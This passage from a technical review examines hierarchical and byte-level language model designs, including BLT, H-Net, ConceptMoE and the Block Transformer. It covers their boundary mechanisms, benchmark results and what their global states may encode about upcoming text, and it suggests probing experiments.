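Another experiment suggests that the global model works much like a flat token model. Pagnoni and colleagues initialised BLT's global model with the weights of Llama 3.1, an ordinary subword model, and continued training. This model scored 63.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, while a BLT trained from scratch with the same compute scored 25.2, about the same as guessing. Weights trained to predict subword tokens were evidently useful for processing patches, which is consistent with Yu and colleagues' comparison of patches with tokens.

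### Writing ahead from one global state

BLT's global model runs once per patch, but its decoder still runs once per byte, and the hardware has to load the decoder's weights each time. Kallini and colleagues developed three faster generation methods, all of which make the decoder generate more bytes than usual from a single global state. The methods therefore give some indication of how much the upcoming text depends on fresh global states.

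The simplest method, BLT-S, needs no new training. The decoder ignores patch boundaries and drafts 8 or 16 bytes in order, using the last available global state throughout. The full model then processes the draft, computes the global states the decoder lacked, and checks each byte against its own top choice. BLT-S keeps the bytes before the first mismatch and replaces the mismatched byte with the full model's choice. The final text is the same as with ordinary greedy decoding.

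BLT-D changes the training. Its decoder also learns to fill in a block of $B$ masked bytes, with $B$ set to 4, 8 or 16. For a patch that starts at byte $s$, training hides each byte of the block with probability $t$ and adds the loss

$$-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{masked}} \log p\big(x_{s+k}\mid \text{partly masked block},\ x_{<s}\big).$$

All positions in the block query the same global state, the one from just before the patch. With 16-byte blocks and patches averaging four bytes, the loss directly trains that state to predict text up to about four patches ahead. BLT's ordinary loss does not directly train it to predict that far ahead.

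BLT-DV uses BLT-D to write a draft and then verifies it as BLT-S does. In its fastest setting, the decoder fills in the whole block in one pass, so it predicts the sixteenth byte without using any of the other fifteen as input. The table gives the percentage of drafted bytes that passed verification in models with three billion parameters. HumanEval and MBPP are tests of writing short programs.

| Task | BLT-S, 8 bytes | BLT-S, 16 bytes | BLT-DV in one pass, 8 bytes | BLT-DV in one pass, 16 bytes |
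|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 87.2 | 69.9 | 84.6 | 60.3 |
| German to English | 87.8 | 70.2 | 81.6 | 70.4 |
| HumanEval | 96.0 | 88.0 | 93.6 | 80.7 |
| MBPP | 94.8 | 84.4 | 91.9 | 71.8 |

A 16-byte draft made in one pass thus yields about 10 to 13 usable bytes on average, or two to three patches. The model as a whole has enough information to predict these bytes before the decoder writes any of them. For BLT-S, the high rates also mean that fresh global states would often not have changed the next few bytes.

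The old global state may not have contained those bytes, because the decoder has 160 million parameters and attends directly to the earlier text. In the translation tasks, that text includes the foreign sentence, so the decoder may be able to translate the next word or two largely from it. Code contains many repeated names and predictable indentation, which may explain its higher rates. All the tests also used greedy decoding, so a matching draft isn't evidence of commitment.

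In French translation with 16-byte blocks, filling in the most certain bytes first raised the share of drafted bytes accepted from 60 to 75 per cent, but took about three times as many decoder passes. Some of the wrong bytes in the one-pass drafts therefore came from predicting them separately, the problem that produced "New City" in Kang and colleagues' example. Kallini and colleagues report that one-pass drafting quickly degrades the text without verification.

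Training for longer blocks lowered benchmark scores. Without verification, the 16-byte version of BLT-D solved 9.8 per cent of the HumanEval problems in a representative setting, compared with 22.6 per cent for ordinary BLT. Even when it predicted one byte at a time, it scored 69.1 on HellaSwag, compared with 75.0 for BLT. Kallini and colleagues attributed this to the need to balance two objectives. They did not examine whether the global states of BLT-D contain more information about later patches than those of BLT.

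None of the four papers on MegaByte and BLT reports probing the global states or intervening on them. A convenient way to start would be to have BLT-S's decoder draft 16 bytes from the usual state and then from the state one or two patches earlier, leaving the preceding bytes unchanged. If the older states worked nearly as well, the decoder would be relying mostly on the preceding bytes or on information that changes slowly, such as the topic. If the drafts became much worse, that would show that the latest state contributes something specific to them, and researchers could then probe that state for the coming words.

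## Learned boundaries in H-Net and its subword successors

BLT uses a separately trained entropy model to find where patches begin. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) introduced H-Net, a byte-level model that learns its boundaries together with the rest of the network. Two later designs, Dynamic Large Concept Models and ConceptMoE, learn boundaries between subword tokens, and the resulting chunks are called "concepts". If the chunks did correspond to concepts, their global states might be easier to read than BLT's.

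### How H-Net places a boundary

H-Net first runs a small encoder over the text, which produces a vector $\hat x_t$ for the byte at each position $t$. The encoder has four Mamba-2 layers, a recurrent type of layer that carries a fixed-size summary of the earlier text forward from byte to byte. A routing module then compares each vector with the one before it:

$$q_t = W_q\hat x_t,\qquad k_{t-1}=W_k\hat x_{t-1},\qquad p_t=\frac12\left(1-\frac{q_t^\top k_{t-1}}{\lVert q_t\rVert\,\lVert k_{t-1}\rVert}\right)$$

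Here $W_q$ and $W_k$ are learned matrices, and the fraction is the cosine of the angle between $q_t$ and $k_{t-1}$. The score $p_t$ is 0 when the two vectors point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point in opposite directions. A new chunk starts wherever $p_t$ is at least 0.5, and the first byte of the text always starts one.

Suppose $k_{t-1}=(3,4)$, which has length 5. If $q_t=(4,3)$, the dot product is 24 and the cosine is $24/25=0.96$, so the score is 0.02 and there is no boundary. If $q_t=(0,-5)$, the cosine is $-20/25=-0.8$ and the score is 0.9, so a new chunk begins.

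Hwang and colleagues chose this rule because they expected neighbouring vectors to differ more where the context or meaning shifts. But the two matrices are separate, so a high score means that training has made a pair of neighbours count as a boundary, not necessarily that the encoder's vectors for them differ much. If $W_q$ equalled $-W_k$, for example, two identical vectors would get a score of 1.

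The next step keeps the encoder's vector at each boundary byte and discards the others. The global model, a transformer with most of the parameters, runs over the remaining vectors. Each one comes from the first byte of its chunk, so it can summarise text only up to that byte. Hwang and colleagues tried averaging or otherwise pooling the vectors in each chunk, but this worked no better. The encoder evidently puts what the global model needs into the boundary vector.

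H-Net then copies each global state to every position from its boundary up to the next one. If the model cuts at spaces, it computes a state at the space after "The old dog" and uses it to predict "slept" and the space that follows. The state precedes the word it helps to predict, as in designs with an explicit causal shift. As in BLT, the first letter sampled after the space still determines the word.

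The decoder, another four Mamba-2 layers, receives the global state plus a linear transformation of the encoder's vector for the current byte. This residual path lets information bypass the global module, because the encoder's vector summarizes all the earlier bytes. The decoder's recurrent layers also maintain their own summary.

### Training a yes-or-no decision

A hard threshold is difficult to train. A small change in $p_t$ usually leaves the boundary where it was, so the next-byte loss gives no indication of which way to adjust the score. H-Net's smoothing module solves this by mixing each new global state with the previous ones:

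$$\bar z_m = P_m\hat z_m+(1-P_m)\bar z_{m-1},$$

where $\hat z_m$ is the global model's output for chunk $m$, $P_m$ is the boundary score at the start of that chunk, and $\bar z_m$ is the state that goes to the decoder. With a score of 0.9, the decoder receives nine-tenths of the new state and one-tenth of the old mixture.

The derivative of $\bar z_m$ with respect to $P_m$ is $\hat z_m-\bar z_{m-1}$, the difference between the new state and the old mixture. Training therefore raises the score when moving towards the new state would improve the predictions, and lowers it when the old mixture would have predicted the coming bytes better. The boundary disappears once the score drops below 0.5. A learned boundary is therefore some evidence that a fresh global state helps predict the bytes that follow, but it doesn't show what information that state adds. $\hat z_m$ is the better state to probe,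 because $\bar z_m$ still contains part of the states for earlier chunks.

A second mechanism pushes the scores towards 0 or 1. H-Net multiplies the state by the confidence of the boundary decision, which is $p_t$ at a boundary and $1-p_t$ elsewhere. It rounds this factor up to 1 when computing the output but uses the unrounded value when computing gradients, a method called a straight-through estimator.

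The model could still avoid the problem by starting a chunk at every byte or at almost none. To prevent this, Hwang and colleagues add a ratio loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ratio}}=\frac{N}{N-1}\Big((N-1)FG+(1-F)(1-G)\Big),$$

where $N$ is the target number of bytes per chunk, $F$ is the fraction of bytes that start a chunk and $G$ is the average boundary score. With a target of six, the loss is 1 when $F$ and $G$ are both one-sixth, 6 when both are one, and 1.2 when both are zero. The gradient acts through $G$, because $F$ changes only in jumps. Its value is $N(NF-1)/(N-1)$, so training lowers the scores when there are too many boundaries and raises them when there are too few.

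The ratio loss has a weight of only 0.03, so the model can miss the target chunk size if that improves its predictions. With a target of six bytes per chunk, H-Net settled at about 4.8 on English text. GPT-2's tokenizer averages 4.6 bytes per token on the same data.

The global model can itself be an H-Net, with its own encoder, routing module and decoder. Hwang and colleagues tested a two-stage version with a target ratio of three at each stage. Its innermost chunks averaged about seven bytes, or a little more than one English word.

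### H-Net against a tokenized transformer

In the main experiments, every model was trained on the same English web text, about 100 billion tokens, with nearly the same compute per byte. To test the learned boundaries, they were compared with a version of H-Net that always cuts at spaces and similar characters. The table gives the results at the larger of two scales. The crossover is the amount of training text after which each H-Net predicted better than the tokenized transformer.

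| Model | Parameters | Bytes per unit | Crossover (bytes) | Final bits per byte | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenized transformer | 1.3 billion | 4.6 | – | 0.730 | 55.5 |
| H-Net, cut at spaces | 1.6 billion | 6.0 | about 200 billion | 0.726 | 57.1 |
| H-Net, one learned stage | 1.3 billion | 4.7 | about 100 billion | 0.728 | 56.2 |
| H-Net, two learned stages | 1.6 billion | 6.9 | about 30 billion | 0.715 | 58.2 |

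The one-stage model overtook the transformer sooner than the space-split model did but finished slightly behind it on both measures, possibly because the one-stage model's shorter chunks left less compute for a large global model. A single stage of learned boundaries had no clear advantage over splitting English at spaces. The two-stage model had as many parameters as the space-split model and did better.

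The smallest leads over the transformer are also uncertain. Hwang and colleagues point out that the usual conversion to bits per byte counts only one way of tokenizing each text, which makes a tokenized model look slightly worse than it is. This doesn't affect the benchmark scores.

Learned boundaries helped more in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. The two-stage model reached 0.703 bits per byte, compared with 0.740 for the tokenized transformer and 0.748 for the space-split H-Net. On code, both H-Nets scored about 0.316, and the transformer scored 0.338.

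### What the cuts line up with

Hwang and colleagues also showed where the models placed boundaries in a sample of English text. The one-stage model cut mostly at spaces. In the two-stage model, the first stage cut at spaces and after the first few characters of words. The second stage produced larger pieces, which were often whole words but also included the list number "(ii)" and the word groups "the backbone" and "such as".

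When the researchers deleted some of the spaces, the one-stage model still often cut between words, so it was not just reacting to the space character. They attribute the cuts near the start of words to the remaining letters becoming easy to predict, which is also the reasoning behind entropy patching. They suggest that further stages might combine words into clauses and sentences, but did not try a third stage.

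These pictures show where H-Net cuts the text, but they are not evidence of what the global states contain. The routing modules place the cuts using vectors that the encoders produce before the innermost global model runs, so replacing that model's weights with random numbers would not move any cut in a given text.

Hwang and colleagues describe the chunks as semantically coherent, but predictability could explain the same examples. "As" is easy to predict after "such", so the model may gain little from a fresh state between them, regardless of what the phrase means. The paper reports no probes of the global states and no interventions on them.

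### Llama as the global model

In another experiment, Hwang and colleagues built a one-stage H-Net around Llama 3.2 3B, an ordinary subword model. They froze Llama's layers and used them as the global model, then trained a new encoder, decoder and routing module, with small adapter networks on either side of Llama. In addition to the next-byte loss, they used losses that trained the routing module to place a boundary at the start of every Llama token and the encoder to match Llama's token vectors.

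After training on 189 billion bytes, this model averaged 61.7 per cent on seven benchmarks, compared with 64.7 for the original Llama. It lost some accuracy on every benchmark, and scored 51.9 on MMLU compared with Llama's 56.1. Hwang and colleagues say it was much stronger than an H-Net trained from scratch on the same amount of data.

Some loss was unavoidable because Llama's token boundaries can depend on letters the model has not yet processed, as with the unfinished "civil aviatio". The routing module still predicted more than 99.5 per cent of boundary decisions correctly, while a rule that cut only at spaces would have scored below 95 per cent.

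The experiment gives a more direct link to flat models than initialising BLT from Llama did, because the borrowed layers stayed frozen. H-Net's global states came from the same computation that a flat model performs on its tokens, apart from the adapters and slightly different inputs. If researchers found forward content in these states, much of it would probably be present in Llama's hidden vectors too.

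### From bytes to subword tokens

*Dynamic Large Concept Models* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies learned boundaries to subword tokens. The model, DLCM, finds the boundaries from its internal vectors, without predefined linguistic units, and groups an average of four tokens into each "concept". It moves about a third of the inference compute into a larger global model, which Qu and colleagues call a reasoning backbone.

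*Dynamic Large Concept Models* (DLCM) reports an average improvement of 2.69 per cent on 12 benchmarks over a baseline with the same inference compute. Its ICLR abstract reports the same improvement but with about 34 per cent less inference compute, which would be considerably more impressive.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptMoE*, object that DLCM had twice as many parameters as the baseline in the compute-matched comparison, which would make it hard to tell how much of the gain came from the chunks rather than the extra parameters. All five ConceptMoE authors also worked on DLCM, so they know the experiment well. They make a similar objection to H-Net, whose parameter count also varied between models.

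ConceptMoE avoids the problem by using a mixture of experts, a network in which each layer contains many alternative subnetworks and runs only a few of them for each token. Grouping tokens saves compute, which Huang and colleagues use to run more experts, widen the global layers or repeat some of those layers, while keeping the total number of parameters the same. They matched all compute except the pairwise comparisons in attention, where grouping saves ConceptMoE further compute.

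The boundary score and ratio loss use H-Net's formulas, with token vectors in place of byte vectors. For each chunk, the global model receives either the sum of the token vectors or only the last one. The global state contributes directly to the query, key and value at every token in each decoder layer. The decoder can also bypass the global model, because it receives the encoder's vector for each token and attends to earlier tokens.

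With 24 billion parameters and about 1.8 tokens per chunk, ConceptMoE averaged 50.9 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 50.0 for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. Converting a pretrained 90-billion-parameter model produced a larger gain in one configuration. The ordinary version scored 40.9, and a converted version that ran more experts scored 41.3. Another converted version, which ran fewer extra experts but repeated eight of its middle layers, scored 46.4. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated layers account for part of that 5.5-point gain.

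### Whether a chunk is a concept

The best evidence that boundary placement matters comes from comparing learned chunks with fixed ones. A 12-billion-parameter model scored an average of 36.4 with learned boundaries averaging two tokens per chunk, 34.2 with every two consecutive tokens joined, and 35.6 with tokens left separate. Learned boundaries may do better than arbitrary pairs because they preserve meaning, or because they group easily predicted tokens together.

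Huang and colleagues also tried a router that scored each token without comparing it with its neighbour. Its training loss was slightly lower than the comparison rule's, but its average benchmark score was only 34.4. They attribute the comparison rule's higher score to its capturing semantic relationships. The benchmark results show that the comparison rule generalised better, but not that semantic relationships are the reason.

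The boundaries were also less definite than the word "concept" suggests. In a version with a target of 1.5 tokens per chunk, many boundary scores clustered around 0.5, so small shifts in the data could add or remove cuts. To make the model more robust, Huang and colleagues randomly flipped some boundary decisions during training, mostly the uncertain ones. The setting they adopted flipped about 4 per cent of decisions and raised the average benchmark score from 28.9 to 30.0. This gain would be surprising if each cut marked the edge of a well-defined concept.

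A later version can divide the same text in three ways. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Multiple Compute Budgets*, trained one ConceptMoE with separate routers for averages of two, four and eight tokens per chunk. All three share the same encoder, global model and decoder, and the setting can change partway through a text. Fu and colleagues compared each setting with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model that used similar compute:

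| Target tokens per chunk | Pretrained: ordinary / multi-ratio | Fine-tuned: ordinary / multi-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.7 / 32.1 | 19.0 / 21.5 |
| 4 | 28.2 / 29.3 | 15.5 / 19.1 |
| 8 | 25.4 / 27.6 | 13.1 / 17.2 |

The multi-ratio model did better in every comparison, and its advantage grew with chunk length. The results suggest that one global model can work with units of very different sizes. They also make it harder to argue that a chunk corresponds to a particular concept, since the operator's choice of compute budget determines whether a phrase is one chunk or several.

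There is less evidence about what the vectors contain. Huang and colleagues say that merging preserves information because ConceptMoE scored 80.7 on a test of finding facts in long documents, compared with 78.9 for the ordinary model. This test measures recall of earlier text, and the decoder's access to individual tokens may explain part of the score. In another test, reducing the decoder's direct access to the global state lowered the average benchmark score from 36.4 to 35.1, though the training loss was slightly better. The state appears to help the decoder, but the test does not show whether the state contains a summary of earlier text or a forecast of later text.

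ConceptMoE would suit the probe comparison with a flat model, because the two models in the pair each had 24 billion total parameters, used similar compute and reached training losses of 1.711 and 1.717. Researchers could also test whether paraphrases of a phrase produce similar global states, as one would expect if those states represent concepts.

Fu and colleagues trained a separate model for each chunk length as well as the shared model, so their models could be used to test whether longer chunks make global states carry information about words further ahead. With eight tokens per chunk, each global state helps the decoder predict about four times as much text as with two. Training might therefore favour information about more distant words, unless the decoder can predict the text mostly from the tokens it has just written.

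### Predicting a chunk's bytes in parallel

A more direct test is to predict several bytes from the global state before the decoder writes any of them. Owodunni, Okocha and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models*, do something close to this in a 373-million-parameter byte-level model with learned boundaries. Its chunks average about 3.0 to 3.8 bytes.

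The model has two output heads. One predicts the next byte and has access to the encoder's byte-level vectors. The other predicts the following bytes in parallel from copies of the global state plus an average of the encoder's vectors over a chunk. An attention mask limits this second head to the previous and current chunks. The second head never receives separate vectors for the earlier bytes, so it is much closer to a strict design than BLT's decoder, although the averaged vectors are still a small bypass around the global module.

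In one analysis, the second head proposed six bytes at each of 100 steps. The model accepted an average of 3.05, or about one chunk. It accepted all six in 15 per cent of steps and none in some others. The coarse vectors therefore often contained enough information to predict the rest of a short chunk, and occasionally part of the next.

In the main experiments, the model accepted a byte whenever it gave that byte a probability of at least 0.9, so acceptance rates reflect the model's confidence and not necessarily its accuracy. An alternative version with independent heads accepted 58 to 65 per cent of its proposals, compared with 46 to 52 per cent for the new head, but produced worse text at similar speeds, which suggests that many of its confident predictions were wrong.

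Owodunni and colleagues therefore also had the next-byte head verify the proposals. Proposing seven or eight bytes instead of three raised the speed by 29 to 37 per cent without lowering output quality, so some of the bytes beyond the third must have passed verification. This is better evidence of forward content than confidence alone, although the proposed bytes still cover about one word.

The second head also does not have access to the byte the first head has just chosen. Where "slept" and "barked" are equally likely, it has to split its probability between them, so no letter of either word is likely to reach a probability of 0.9. The bytes it accepts tend to come from places where the earlier text leaves little choice, so they are not evidence that the global state has settled on one of several plausible words.

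## The Block Transformer and its context embeddings

In the Block Transformer, the local model gets all of its information about earlier blocks from one global state vector, which the paper calls a context embedding. Ho and colleagues posted the paper in June 2024 and revised it that November. They also briefly tried to interpret these vectors, so there is some direct evidence about what they contain, which is missing for MegaByte, BLT and H-Net.

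### From four tokens to two prefixes

In the main version, each block has four tokens, and an embedder joins their vectors end to end. In the largest model, each token vector has 512 numbers, so the block vector has 2,048. Ho and colleagues tried running a small transformer over the tokens first, but this did not improve the predictions.

The global model, or block decoder, runs over the block vectors, and its output for block $j$ is the context embedding $g_j$. A learned projection $W$ turns $g_j$ into two vectors called prefixes. The local model, or token decoder, processes these as if they were two tokens placed in front of the next block:

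$$(r_{j,1},\,r_{j,2}) = W g_j,\qquad p_L\big(x_{j+1,k}\,\big|\,r_{j,1},\,r_{j,2},\,x_{j+1,1},\dots,x_{j+1,k-1}\big)$$

To predict "fell" in "while the rain fell", the token decoder attends to five vectors: the two prefixes and the vectors for "while", "the" and "rain". To predict "while", it attends only to the prefixes, and the prediction comes from its output at the second prefix.

Ho and colleagues compared prefixes with adding the context embedding to the token vectors, as MegaByte does, and with letting the token decoder query it through cross-attention. Prefixes gave the lowest loss. Using more of them lowered it further, but the researchers used two to limit computation. All the prefixes come from the same context embedding, so extra ones give the token decoder more capacity to process it but no new information about earlier text.

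### Equal quality with more parameters

Ho and colleagues trained Block Transformers and flat transformers on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of English text. The table compares their largest flat model with three Block Transformers. Parameter counts exclude token embeddings. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from its broader context. Speed is in thousands of tokens per second on an H100 GPU, first for a 2,048-token prompt with a 128-token output, then for a 128-token prompt with a 2,048-token output.

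| Model | Parameters | Training loss | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | Speed, long prompt | Speed, long output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 302 million | 2.224 | 20.1 | 10.0 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Block | 302 million | 2.445 | 27.7 | 29.5 | 21.0 | 44.1 |
| Block | 805 million | 2.268 | 21.4 | 16.5 | 19.8 | 42.5 |
| Block | 1.2 billion | 2.188 | 19.1 | 12.2 | 12.4 | 25.7 |

The flat model's loss fell between those of the two larger Block Transformers, which generated text roughly 12 to 25 times as fast. Ho and colleagues summarise the speedup as 10 to 20 times at equal quality. The Block Transformer needs about three or four times as many parameters to reach that quality, and it takes longer to train. Most of the speed comes from the smaller key-value cache, which lets the GPU work on many more texts at once. The smaller Block Transformers were slightly slower than flat models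 when generating one text at a time.

The largest Block Transformer did worse than the flat model on LAMBADA despite its lower training loss. The context embedding may drop earlier details that the last word depends on. Another possible cause is that the three Block Transformers in the table were trained without random padding. Ho and colleagues later adopted this padding and found that leaving it out hurt LAMBADA scores in particular.

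A second research group has since obtained a similar speed advantage. *PHOTON* (Ichikawa, Takagi and colleagues, 2025) compared flat models and Block Transformers with its own design, which can stack several levels of grouping. The Block Transformer with 1.2 billion parameters ran about 16 times as fast as a flat model with 600 million, and their WikiText perplexities were close, at 22.8 and 22.4. A flat model with 1.2 billion parameters had a perplexity of 19.7.

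### Loss at each position in a block

Ho and colleagues also measured the loss separately at each of the four positions in a block. The loss starts high, falls as the token decoder gets some local tokens to work with, and rises again towards the end. Block boundaries are fixed, as in MegaByte, so the text itself can't explain the rise. Ho and colleagues attribute it to a lack of global context in the context embedding, which leaves the token decoder less certain about the later tokens.

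The chain rule for mutual information makes this explanation more precise. The information about the next block that the past contains but the context embedding has lost is a sum over positions:

$$I(U_{\le j};\,U_{j+1}\mid g_j)=\sum_{k=1}^{4} I\big(U_{\le j};\,x_{j+1,k}\,\big|\,g_j,\,x_{j+1,1},\dots,x_{j+1,k-1}\big)$$

With an ideal token decoder, each term would be the extra loss at position $k$ compared with an ideal model with access to the whole past. A rise at the end of the block would then mean that the state lacks more of the information needed to predict the last token. A real token decoder adds its own errors, so the measured curve doesn't give these terms directly. Subtracting the loss of a strong flat model at the same positions would give a better estimate.

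The researchers then moved parameters between the two decoders while keeping the total constant. A larger block decoder lowered the loss at the first position in each block, and a larger token decoder lowered it at later positions. The improvement at the first position is evidence that the context embedding contains information about upcoming tokens. The token decoder had become smaller and has only the context embedding to use at that position, so the better predictions must have come from a more useful embedding. The embedding is unlikely to have been just a more accurate copy of the last word.

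Nothing indicates that the context embedding determines what the block will contain. The largest model's training loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 9, so the next token is usually still uncertain even given the context embedding and the block's earlier tokens. The block decoder is also deterministic, so it cannot sample one of several possible continuations and commit to it.

### A state from the middle of the network

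The same experiments led to a different division of parameters from MegaByte's. Yu and colleagues had recommended a global model about six times as large as the local one. Ho and colleagues tested five ratios between 5:1 and 1:5 and found that an equal split worked best for four-token blocks at all three model sizes. The two results are compatible because Yu and colleagues held training compute constant, which favours the global model since it runs only once per patch, while Ho and colleagues held the number of parameters constant. Shorter blocks favoured a larger block decoder.

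When the two halves of the network have equal depth, the context embedding comes from the middle. In the largest model, twelve layers produce it and another twelve process the prefixes and local tokens before the model samples a token. The context embedding may therefore resemble a middle-layer vector in a flat model more than the final vector that the output layer turns into next-token probabilities.

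Two experiments support this comparison. In the first, Ho and colleagues cut a trained flat model in half and used its lower layers to initialise the block decoder and its upper layers to initialise the token decoder. After further training on 30 billion tokens, a tenth of the usual amount, the model nearly matched a Block Transformer trained from scratch on the full amount. In the second, they set the block length to one token, which makes the model almost the same as a flat one, except that the upper half of its layers can't attend to earlier text. Its loss matched the flat model's at 70 per cent of training, so a single middle-layer vector can hold most of what the upper layers need to predict the next token.

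When a block has four tokens, the context embedding must carry more information, because the token decoder generates all four tokens from that same embedding. The flat model's upper layers, by contrast, can attend to earlier text again before each token.

### Retrieving a number through the context embedding

Ho and colleagues tested whether the Block Transformer could retrieve specific details from far back in the text. They took about 2,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays and hid in them a sentence giving a seven-digit "magic number" for a randomly chosen city. They prompted the model for the number in two ways, either with a question or by repeating the hidden sentence word for word up to the number.

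With the question, the 1.2-billion-parameter Block Transformer gave the right number in 84.0 per cent of cases, compared with 70.8 per cent for the flat model with about 300 million parameters. The Block Transformer with about 800 million parameters, which has a slightly higher training loss than that flat model, scored 69.9 per cent. With the repeated sentence, all the Block Transformers tested scored between 97.6 and 98.6 per cent, and the two larger flat models scored 98.6 and 99.9 per cent.

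Ho and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can handle long texts even though it compresses the context into a single embedding. The compression is less severe than that suggests, because the block decoder can attend to every earlier block vector, including those for the hidden sentence, so no single vector has to hold all 2,000 tokens. The context embedding only has to hold what the token decoder needs for the next block.

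In this test, that includes the digits themselves. The token decoder has no access to the hidden sentence, and with nine million seven-digit numbers, it can't guess the right one. A number of this length takes more than one token, so unless a block boundary separates those tokens, one context embedding has to specify several of them before the token decoder has written any. Because the number is random, its earlier digits don't help predict later ones.

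The retrieval results are therefore good evidence that a context embedding can contain part of the next block in some detail. The embedding also affects the output, since it is the token decoder's only source for the digits. But the results don't show commitment to one of several possible continuations, because the task requires copying from earlier text, which fully determines the answer. They also don't show that the embedding contains information about blocks after the next one, because the block decoder can look up any remaining digits when it runs again.

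### The tokens nearest to each prefix

Ho and colleagues tried to read the context embedding directly. The token decoder takes in prefixes and token vectors at the same layer, so they could compare the two. For each prefix, they listed the three closest vectors in the token decoder's table of about 50,000 tokens. They did this with the 1.2-billion-parameter model on seven passages from the Pile and showed five blocks from each.

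The table gives the results for two of the passages. In each passage, the next row contains the block that the token decoder would have to predict. Words that appear twice in a cell are separate tokens, for instance with and without a leading space.

| Passage | Block just read | Nearest to first prefix | Nearest to second prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burials | the medieval Jewish community | "and", ",", "the" | "community", "Community", "community" |
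| | , who were not | "the", "and", "." | "not", "were", "are" |
| | allowed to bury their | "maybe", "LOSS", "and" | "their", "Their", "Their" |
| | dead within the city | "LOSS", "removed", "otten" | "City", "City", "city" |
| | , would take bodies | "deteriorated", "iding", "pped" | "body", "bodies", "Body" |
| A walk | (line breaks and asterisks) Length | "the", end-of-text marker, "and" | "length", "length", "Length" |
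| | (asterisks) : 2 miles | "the", "and", "in" | "miles", "km", "mile" |
| | ; two to four | "the", "079", "and" | "four", "two", "4" |
| | hours (line breaks) It | "the", "in", "and" | "It", "It", "it" |
| | 's fitting to start | "the", "305", "," | "start", "started", "starts" |

The second prefix is nearly always close to the last token of the block just read, or to a variant of it. Ho and colleagues suggest this helps the token decoder predict the first token of the next block. The tokens near the first prefix are mostly very common words, the end-of-text marker or fragments with no apparent connection to the passage. Ho and colleagues call these tokens uninterpretable and think the first prefix mainly carries the global context. They conclude that context embeddings compress the context "rather than outlining the next block".

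Some entries look like forecasts, but with more than 200 tokens listed, a few will seem to fit by chance. "Removed" is close to the first prefix just before the text describes taking bodies away. The comma after "community" is one of the three tokens listed for that block, but the comma and other common tokens appear for many blocks. The lists seem to support Ho and colleagues' conclusion.

### Does the evidence rule out an outline?

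The sample has only seven passages. Ho and colleagues drew them at random, but all of them read like travel writing, apparently about Britain, and they may even come from the same guidebook. The analysis also has no score, no comparison with a flat model and no measure of how close the nearest tokens are.

The position of the second prefix may largely explain why the last token of the previous block stands out in it, whatever else it contains. A flat model predicts the next token from the position of the last one. In the token decoder, the second prefix occupies that position at the start of a block. If the prefix resembles the missing token, the decoder can use the same computation there as it uses inside the block.

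A list of nearest tokens also gives little information about the rest of the vector. The prefixes in this model have 2,048 dimensions. If the 50,000 token vectors pointed in random directions, the closest one to an unrelated vector would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1. A token with a similarity of 0.2 would easily rank first but account for 4 per cent of the vector's squared length. Real token vectors do not point in random directions, but the list could still miss most of what a prefix contains.

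Experiments on other models show how misleading this kind of reading can be. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained short sequences of vectors that, like the Block Transformer's prefixes, stood in the input alongside ordinary tokens. They trained the vectors both to make a frozen GPT-2 model perform a task, such as judging whether a review was positive, and to lie close to the tokens of an unrelated text. On average, the nearest tokens reproduced at least 94 per cent of that text on four of the five tasks, and accuracy fell by 2 per cent or less.

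Khashabi and colleagues set out to produce misleading vectors, which ordinary training may not produce. Producing them was also considerably harder with four vectors than with longer sequences, and the Block Transformer has only two. Their experiment shows that a vector's nearest token need not reveal what the vector does, but it doesn't measure how often the nearest token is misleading in practice.

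More recent work suggests that the first prefix may look uninterpretable only because Ho and colleagues compared it with the wrong vectors. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn image patches into vectors for a language model. An automated judge found 32 per cent of these vectors interpretable when they were compared with the model's table of token vectors, and 68 per cent when they were compared with vectors that the language model had computed for words in about three million captions. The same method could work for context embeddings. Researchers could store them for a large body of text, find the nearest neighbours of a given one, and check whether the blocks that follow them are more alike than one would expect from the preceding text.

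Ho and colleagues' further argument about the first prefix is that later tokens in a block attend to it strongly. But transformers often attend strongly to whatever comes first in a sequence, even when it has little meaning, and Ho and colleagues report this behaviour in their own block decoder. The first prefix always comes first in the token decoder's sequence, so it might attract attention for the same reason. If it carries little information, most of the information about earlier text has to reach the token decoder through the second prefix, along with the last token.

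The larger difficulty is that compressing the past and outlining the next block aren't mutually exclusive. The embedding has to compress the past because there is no other route for information about earlier blocks, but it can also forecast, and it evidently does in the number test. The nearest-token lists make it unlikely that a prefix is just a vector for one of the coming words, but they can't rule out a forecast spread across many dimensions.

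Ho and colleagues did not train probes on the context embeddings or intervene on them. The strict design would make the results of both unusually easy to interpret. The token decoder already assigns a probability to every possible next block given a context embedding, so researchers could sample many blocks from one embedding and see what they have in common. Any shared content would be something the model uses. Repeating this with embeddings from other passages that end in the same token would show how much of that content depends on the last token alone.

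A simple way to test Ho and colleagues' reading of the second prefix would be to remove the part of it that points towards its nearest token. If only the first token of the next block became harder to predict, that would support their reading. If the content of the whole block changed, the removed part would carry more than information about the last token.

### Training the state to match the next block

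Ho and colleagues also tried to make the block decoder predict the next block explicitly, by training its output to match that block's input vector. They wanted to speed up generation, since the token decoder could write several blocks in parallel if the block decoder predicted their vectors accurately. They report, without figures, that both a squared-error loss and a contrastive loss made performance worse.

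The way the embedder works suggests one reason for the squared-error result. A block's input vector $v_{j+1}$ is four token vectors $e(x_{j+1,k})$ joined end to end, so the error of a prediction $\hat v$ splits into four separate parts:

$$\lVert \hat v-v_{j+1}\rVert^2=\sum_{k=1}^{4}\lVert \hat v_k-e(x_{j+1,k})\rVert^2$$

The best value for the fourth part is the average vector of all the tokens that might come fourth, given only the text before the block. The same averaging put the squared-error prediction midway between New York and Los Angeles, but here it applies to each position separately. The usual next-token loss does not require this averaging, because the token decoder already has "New" or "Los" when it predicts the second word.

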